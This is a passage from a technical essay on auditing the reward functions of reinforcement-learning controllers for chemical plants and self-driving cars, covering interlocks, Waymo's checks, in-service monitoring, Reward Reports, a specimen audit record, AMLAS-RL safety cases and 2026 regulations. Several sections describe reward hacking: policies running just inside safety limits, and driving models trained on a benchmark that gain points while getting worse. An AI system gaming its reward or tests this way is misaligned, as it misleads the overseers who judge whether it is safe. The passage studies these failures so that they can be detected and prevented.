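The method enforces the limit only on average. In the example, one shift in four spends 8 minutes outside specification, and a customer who rejects any shift with more than 5 would reject those shifts. The limit also holds only for the simulator and the measurements used in training. If the limit is on crashes, and they almost never happen in training, the program has hardly any data from which to set the penalty.

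Plants therefore also have *interlocks*, simple mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold, or shut equipment down when a measurement passes a limit. An interlock might close the steam valve at a set pressure, whatever the policy commands. It should have its own pressure sensor, because a faulty shared sensor could give both the policy and the interlock a wrong reading. Engineers can test the interlock by feeding it a high reading and seeing whether the valve closes. But an interlock doesn't prevent bad trade-offs within its limits, such as using too much steam or making slightly impure product.

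### Waymo's validation layer and Critic

A car in traffic needs a more complicated check than an interlock, because stopping can be dangerous. Waymo's August 2026 account of its technology describes a separate onboard *validation layer* that checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision.

The *Critic*, another separate system, looks for bad driving in records from the road and simulation. It covers comfort and smoothness as well as safety and traffic law, and Waymo uses its findings to improve the driving system. Waymo says that without the Critic, the driving system might end up evaluating itself.

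In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says that competitors add risk by relying on a single AI system for everything. Waymo has an interest in this argument, but the advantage of an independent check is easy to calculate. Suppose a driving system proposes a dangerous plan once every 10,000 miles, and the check misses 1 per cent of these plans. If the errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once every million miles. If both systems misread the same scene in 10 per cent of the dangerous cases, and the check misses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest, one gets through about every 92,000 miles.

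It is therefore most important to establish whether the checks are independent of the driving system, but Waymo has published too little for outsiders to judge. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one foundation model at the centre of its whole approach, so the driving system and the checks may share some errors. The August account omits how often the validation layer blocks a plan and how often it is wrong.

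The validation layer also uses some reinforcement learning, so its own reward may need an audit. If engineers use the Critic's assessments to train the driving system, those assessments become part of the proxy reward, and the engineers need another held-out metric to check the result.

### Policies that press against their limits

One objection to external limits is that a policy can learn to operate right at them. Under the third version of the CIRCLES reward, the simulated car kept the largest gap that its rules allowed. The rule worked as a limit, but it also determined the car's normal behaviour, which nobody had intended. The researchers corrected this by changing the reward.

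Running close to a limit can also reduce the safety margin. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. It will fail about once in 1,000 years if operators trigger it once a year, but about once in ten years if a policy runs close enough to the limit to trigger it twice a week.

Engineers can discourage this by penalising the policy whenever a safety rule has to override it. In Lichtlé and colleagues' reward, each step with a gap outside the permitted range loses 0.6 points. Following at 6 seconds instead of 2 loses 0.02 points a step through another term, so one step outside the range loses as much as 30 steps at the larger gap. A penalty that applies only beyond the limit does not discourage the policy from running just inside it, so a penalty that grows gradually as the policy approaches the limit is better for that.

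Running close to a limit can be acceptable if the controller leaves a margin for disturbances and sensor errors. A column controller, for example, saves steam by working near the purity limit. A steadier controller can safely use a smaller margin. At Yokkaichi, the policy keeps the liquid level within 5 per cent of its target, and the plant's staff hope to reduce this to about 2 per cent.

An auditor can check whether a limit is preventing behaviour that the reward favours by switching the limit off in the simulator and continuing to train the policy. If the policy then crosses the limit and its return rises, the reward favours behaviour that only the limit prevents. Engineers should then correct the reward as well as keeping the limit, because somebody may later relax the limit or reuse the policy on a machine that doesn't have it.

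### What to monitor in service

After release, engineers should log the policy version, the action the policy proposed, and the action the machine carried out. Any difference between the two actions is an *intervention*, and the log should record which rule or person caused it. The log should also include the distance to each limit, because a policy can stay just inside its limits without causing an intervention.

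The number of interventions varies by chance from week to week, so engineers need a threshold for investigating. Suppose an approved policy causes an average of four interventions a week, and they happen independently. The chance of ten or more in a week is only 0.8 per cent, so an alarm set at ten would go off by mistake about once every two and a half years. If a fault doubles the average to eight, the alarm has a 28 per cent chance of going off each week, and engineers would wait an average of three to four weeks for it. They should investigate every serious intervention.

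They should also keep logging each reward term and comparing it with metrics that the reward doesn't use. The pattern of changes suggests where to look first:

| Return | Held-out metric | Interventions | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Worse | Unchanged | Reward hacking, or a sensor that flatters the policy |
| Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged | An outcome missing from the reward |
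| Unchanged | Unchanged | More | A policy that runs closer to its limits |
| Lower | Worse | More | A change in the machine or its surroundings |

Some reward terms are hard to measure outside a simulator. A CIRCLES car could record its own acceleration but not the fuel used by the 24 vehicles behind it, which researchers needed the roadside cameras to estimate. On a road without cameras, engineers could not monitor the most important term in the reward. In such cases, they can measure the outcome occasionally on a sample of roads or batches.

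Monitoring reduces harm only if someone can act on it. Before release, the owner should decide which results will require stopping the policy, who has the authority to stop it, and what will take over. At Yokkaichi, staff say they can go back to the current model if a new one doesn't work, and operators can return to conventional control. Returning to conventional control depends on people who still know how to adjust the two valves by hand, so it would be sensible to let them practise after four years of automatic operation.

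## What an audit record should contain and what the rules require

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa have published a good deal about their column at Yokkaichi, but not its reward formula. To judge that reward, a customer, insurer or regulator would need a written record of what the policy optimises, how the designers chose it and what their tests found. Researchers have proposed templates for such a record, and current rules for vehicles and machines require parts of it.

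### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard document for systems that learn from feedback. It has six sections:

| Section | What the designers fill in |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates during which the reward is in use |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the quantities in the reward, other quantities to watch, and known cases of reward hacking |
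| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How the designers chose and scaled the reward terms, how they measure each one, and which algorithm they use |
| Evaluation | Tests before release, how well they predict behaviour in service, and the standards to meet |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, which events call for an earlier review, and a log of changes |

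The second section includes what Gilbert and colleagues call *oversight metrics*, which are important measures that the reward leaves out. The designers have to explain why they omitted them. For the CIRCLES cars in Tennessee, average journey time would be a sensible oversight metric. The same section would list the early version of the reward that led simulated cars to crash. Under implementation, the team would have to explain how it measures the fuel use of the vehicles behind each car.

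Gilbert and colleagues consider the change log the main difference between a Reward Report and other documents about machine learning, which usually describe a model at one moment. Each entry gives the date of a change and the reason for it. Their report on MovieLens, a website that recommends films, shows how easily a log can omit a change to the reward. The site ranks films by a score that weights the user's predicted rating at 0.9 and recent popularity at 0.1. Until version 4.0, in 2014, the score used only the predicted rating. The log entry for version 4.0 lists a new interface, new recommendation models and a new source of film posters, but not the new term in the reward, which appears only in another section. A log for a car or plant should therefore give the reward its own version number.

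The other examples cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, and Project Flow, a framework for traffic in which automated cars mix with human drivers. Some entries for MuZero are "Not documented" or "N/A", which at least shows outsiders where the gaps are. Gilbert and colleagues wrote these reports themselves, with help from Meta's team for BlenderBot 3, and invite others to add to a public collection. The examples show that people can fill in the form, but not that any carmaker or plant operator uses it.

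### A record for vehicles and factories

The template suits many kinds of system, so it has no separate fields for the discount factor, the step length or the conditions that end a run. It also doesn't require designers to state what level of risk the reward accepts. A record for a vehicle or factory controller needs these details, in an order that lets a reader compare the reward with the objective before seeing the results:

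| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended objective | What the owner wants, who else is affected, and what they want |
| 2. Problem specification | Reward formula and code, discount factor, step length, end conditions, sensors, simulator version, and limits outside the reward |
| 3. Origin of each weight | A price, a safety target, human comparisons or trial and error, with all earlier values |
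| 4. Evidence | Results of checks on the formula, the measurements, human rankings, trained policies and staged release, including failed tests |
| 5. Unresolved faults | The worst likely result of each fault, what limits it, and who accepted it |
| 6. Release conditions | The first stage, the results needed to continue, the results that stop the policy, and what then takes over |
| 7. Reasons to reopen the audit | Changes that make some of the evidence out of date |

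The second part should include at least one recorded run with its return, so that an outsider can calculate the return from the documents and check whether it matches the recorded one.

The origin of a weight matters when conditions change. If the designers derived a penalty for bad product from the price of steam, they know how to adjust it when steam becomes more expensive. But if they chose the penalty because the policy looked right, they can't calculate a new one from the new price and have to repeat the tuning.

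An audit record should include failed tests because an outsider can't interpret a success without them. A policy that passed the only test its designers ran is better supported than one that passed the twentieth after nineteen revisions.

### A specimen for the distillation column

This sample record uses the invented column from the earlier examples, with one reward and four checkpoints. Checkpoint 2 is the release candidate. All figures are averages for an eight-hour shift, and the operators' figures are also invented.

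| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended objective | Use less steam than the operators, who use 92 tonnes, with no more than their 25 minutes of bad product and no faster valve wear. Those affected are the operators, maintenance staff, the next unit and customers. |
| 2. Problem specification | Subtract 1 point per tonne of steam and 0.2 per minute in which the analyser reads above 2 per cent impurity. Steps last one minute, the discount factor is 0.99, and runs last one shift. A missing reading makes the reward invalid. |
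| 3. Origin of each weight | Steam is the unit of value. The plant manager's choices between pairs of runs put a minute of bad product between 0.15 and 0.3 points. An earlier version used 0.1. |
| 4. Evidence | Checkpoint 2 uses 84 tonnes of steam, makes bad product for 21 minutes according to the laboratory, and moves the valves 95 times. The code passed its unit tests. Checkpoint 4 made bad product for 48 minutes, of which the analyser registered 10. |
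| 5. Unresolved faults | The reward has no term for valve movement, and checkpoint 3 moved the valves 310 times. Some operating conditions make the analyser read too low. No test has covered slow clogging of the heat exchanger. |
| 6. Release conditions | Operators enter the policy's settings by hand for three months before it gets direct control. Software allows at most 120 valve movements a shift. The policy stops if the laboratory finds over 10 more minutes of bad product per shift than the analyser, averaged over a week. The shift supervisor can stop it at any time, and conventional control takes over. |
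| 7. Reasons to reopen | A new weight, further training, a different analyser or feed, or a change to the valve limit |

An outsider can find several problems in this short record. The first is that longer training runs alone wouldn't teach the policy to avoid clogging, because at a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, an effect eight hours away counts for only 0.8 per cent of its value. The owner needs either regular measurements of the heat exchanger or a limit outside the reward.

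Further training is on the list because checkpoints 3 and 4 were trained on the same reward as the candidate. An engineer who trained checkpoint 2 for longer without changing the reward formula could get the overactive valves or the misread product.

If the team used valve movements and laboratory results to choose checkpoint 2, the record still needs a comparison on a metric the team did not use to make that choice.

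### Evidence that should stop a release

Nearly every reward has some fault, so a record with no unresolved faults probably reflects a weak search. The owner can reasonably accept a reward with two overlapping terms or a history of trial and error, if somebody explains why the remaining risk is small. Other findings should stop the release until engineers have dealt with them:

| Finding | What would allow the release |
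|---|---|
| The reward ranks a severe accident above a safe result | A corrected reward and a policy retrained on it |
| The candidate gets a higher return than the present controller but a worse real outcome | A policy that does better on the real outcome in new tests |
| A known bad event passes through the measurements without a penalty | Repaired measurements and repeated policy tests |
| An interlock fails, or relies on the same sensor as the policy | A separate interlock that passes its test |
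| The tested policy is not the version due for release | The same tests on the right version |
| Nobody on duty can stop the policy, or nothing can safely take over | A successful practice handover |

After the first finding, an owner may want to rely on an external limit instead of retraining. This is defensible for a short trial if engineers have tested the limit independently, but training on the same reward will keep pushing later versions towards the accident.

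The owner should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team that has spent a year on a policy will be tempted to decide that 28 minutes of bad product is close enough to 25. The marks should also allow for chance, because a policy that averages 24 minutes over five shifts may still have a long-run average of 25 or more.

### Building a safety case around a learned controller

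Engineers in safety-critical industries often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a six-stage method for doing this for machine learning, from defining the safety requirements to checking the component in its finished system. The method produces 34 separate pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an automatic emergency brake.

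*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method into AMLAS-RL. In the original, developers prepare data sets for training and testing. A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data as it acts, so AMLAS-RL replaces the data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they build the policy.

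Developers record the reward function in a log of their design choices. If the policy hacks the reward, they may have to improve the safety requirements they based it on. Once the policy is part of the larger system, engineers log whole sequences of behaviour that led to a failure, since a single action may look harmless. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for its load.

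The method was tested on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out. The vehicle had to succeed in at least 60 per cent of missions, collide in no more than 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
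| Separate team, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Separate team, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle seemed to pass until the separate team started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that it wasn't ready and advised returning to the planning stage. This result is a good reason to use a second team with its own tests.

An auditor should also question weaknesses in the example. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 58 per cent. The time limit presumably applies to each mission, but the table gives only averages. The average would still be 15.5 if half the missions took 5 steps in unsafe zones and the other half took 26.

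The printed reward formula has a sign error. It subtracts a penalty from the progress towards the goal, but the penalty for a collision is −10, so a collision adds 10 points. The low collision rate suggests that the code had the right sign. There is also an error in the formulas for a *model checker*, software that calculates the probability of an event in a simplified model of the vehicle. The formula meant to require success in at least 60 per cent of missions uses the number that stands for a collision. Neither error necessarily affected the experiment, but if the code was correct, an audit record containing only the printed formulas would describe a different reward and test from those used.

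AMLAS-RL doesn't include a separate check of the reward before training, such as comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked vehicle. It assumes the initial safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. It covers only safety, so a column controller that wastes steam or wears out valves could pass. An auditor can add the missing checks to AMLAS-RL's development log and verification plan without changing its six stages.

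### Who should audit, and what they need to see

The designers should run the first checks because they know the machine and can fix a fault within hours. But they have also adjusted the reward until its results looked right to them, so a separate team should decide whether the evidence is good enough for release. In a small company, an engineer from another department could do this. When a failure could kill people outside the company, an external auditor is the safer choice.

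An auditor's independence depends partly on who receives the results. An auditor who reports to the manager responsible for the launch date has a reason to overlook a fault, and so does an outside firm that expects to lose its next contract if it finds one. The owner can reduce this pressure by paying a fixed fee and sending the findings to someone who doesn't gain from an early release.

Even a well-hidden test plan provides an independent test only once. When the developers in Imrie and colleagues' example learn that the vehicle struggles near the obstacle, they can add starts there to its training. This is the right repair, but the same 250 trials are then no longer independent, so the auditor needs new situations of a similar kind for the next version.

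What the auditor can find out depends on the access the company gives:

| Access | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| Published results | Whether the numbers are consistent and the samples large enough |
| The finished policy in a simulator | How it behaves in situations that the auditor chooses |
| Scores for the auditor's own runs | Whether the reward ranks good runs above bad ones |
| Reward code, training program and logs | Whether retraining or an attacker finds an exploit |
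| The real machine, with separate instruments | Whether the measurements match the events |

An audit of the reward needs at least the third kind of access, and a full audit needs the last two.

Companies can reasonably object to publishing all this, because a good reward can take years to tune and a competitor could copy it quickly. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor solves much of the problem, but the public then has to rely on the auditor's word.

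A company that scores the auditor's runs without showing the formula can still reveal the reward's weights. If the column reward has just two weights, two runs are enough. A run with 80 tonnes of steam and no bad product scores −80, so each tonne of steam subtracts 1 point. Adding 10 minutes of bad product lowers the score to −82, so each minute subtracts 0.2 points. A company can protect the weights better by saying only which of two runs scores higher. As with the plant manager's choices, each answer then gives only an upper or lower limit for a weight, though many answers would still narrow it down.

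The public version of the record can leave out the reward formula and still list the outcomes the formula includes, those it omits, the unresolved faults and the conditions for stopping the policy. For a vehicle, it should also give the crash rate at which driving and staying parked receive the same reward. This figure reveals little about how to build a competing car, and it matters to everyone who shares the road with the vehicle.

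### What the rules cover in October 2026

| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, 2022 | The finished vehicle function and shortcomings in its design |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | AI in vehicles, including training generally |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, first issued in 2020 | The safety case for an autonomous product, including training generally |
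| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | The finished system, its testing and the company's safety management |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from January 2027 | The finished machine, with special treatment for some learned safety components |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk products | Due to apply from August 2028 | Training generally, and a description of what the system optimises |

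ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Reward faults fit this description, since a car that runs stop signs because its reward omits them is working as trained. ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar thinking to AI components, and UL 4600 focuses on the argument that the whole product is safe. All three are broad enough to include a reward audit, but a company's claim to follow them doesn't show that anyone has done one.

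A UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. There are two versions because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle rules. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, does not require members to accept each other's approvals. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after adoption, perhaps because the two agreements have different procedures.

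WAM reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the car drives at least as well as a competent human, and monitor it after release. They must also show that their virtual tests are credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the version for the 1998 agreement, manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and set out the results in a safety case. These summaries list no requirement to disclose or test a reward function. A manufacturer could include a reward audit in its safety case, but apparently could also rely on the car's behaviour alone.

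Simulator documentation may be the part of the rules most useful to a reward auditor. A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to describe the scope and limits of each simulation tool. If the same simulator trains the policy, its limits also show which events the reward can't penalise. The rules will come with guidance on what counts as evidence, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft due for discussion in September. Regulators could use such guidance to request evidence about the reward without changing the rules.

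In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply directly. That part already covered cars and other vehicles whose designs need official approval before sale. The European Commission has to bring the Act's requirements into the industry rules for these products. For machinery, it must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that until technical standards exist, manufacturers still have to assess the risks using the current state of science and technology.

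The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* treats this category as the central issue for industrial users. A policy that performs a safety function and keeps learning in service clearly belongs in it. A frozen policy is harder to classify because its behaviour developed during training but no longer changes.

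Many factory policies may fall outside these rules for another reason. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control is not a safety component. A controller that saves steam seems to fit this description, but if its failure would endanger people, it counts as a safety component whatever its purpose. The owner therefore has to check whether the policy could endanger people by how it operates the valves, as well as the objective in the first part of the audit record.

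The change affects machinery only. A European distillation column may count as pressure equipment, to which the AI Act's high-risk rules can still apply directly from August 2028. These rules come closest to requiring a description of the reward, because the technical documentation must explain what the system is designed to optimise and how much its different parameters matter. A company could probably meet this requirement with a paragraph about saving steam and keeping the product pure. The rules don't clearly require the discount factor, the history of the weights or a test of whether the reward ranks bad runs below good ones. If the Commission carries the requirement over to machinery in detail, robot makers will have to provide a similar description.

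Under the Omnibus, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Most tools and components released under free and open-source licences are exempt. A plant owner who buys a learned controller can ask for the same terms in the contract, even where the law doesn't require them, and should name the reward code in those terms.

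### The case for judging only the finished system

Many of these rules concentrate on the finished system, for good reasons. A car's behaviour is what injures a pedestrian, whatever reward was used in training. Tests of behaviour apply equally to learned policies and hand-written controllers, remain valid when engineers change their training methods, and don't expose trade secrets. A faulty reward also often does no harm. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the true reward didn't fall for four of the nine flawed proxies as the networks grew, so a rule that banned every flawed reward would have rejected some acceptable policies.

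This argument is strong when the policy is frozen, failures are common enough to count, and the tests measure everything that matters. For example, if a robot that loads tablets thousands of times a day drops fewer than the old one and damages none, a complaint about its reward formula should carry little weight.

The argument is weaker for rare or slow harm, because a trial as short as the 35 days at Yokkaichi can't rule it out. The reward formula helps here because an auditor can use it to identify which rare situations to test. For example, if the formula scores running a long red light above waiting, the auditor can test long red lights.

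Test results for a finished policy apply only to that version, but a fault in the reward carries over to every later version trained with that reward. A regulator who tests only finished policies would have to repeat all the tests after each retraining, or accept the new version because the old one was safe.

Developers can also train policies on published tests. Several driving models trained directly on a benchmark score gained points while getting worse at something the score didn't measure. If an approval test is used as the reward, a good result on it is no longer independent evidence. The regulator can keep some tests secret, but to choose them well, it needs to know what the policy was trained on.

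The decision to release a policy should still rest ultimately on its behaviour. A policy that spoils more product than the present controller shouldn't run, even if its reward looks sensible. When the behaviour looks good but the reward has a known fault, the owner should consider how much of the possible harm the tests could have detected. For the tablet-loading robot, the tests may have been able to detect nearly all of it. A car will meet situations no test has covered, so the fault is a reason to keep the first release small or to retrain.
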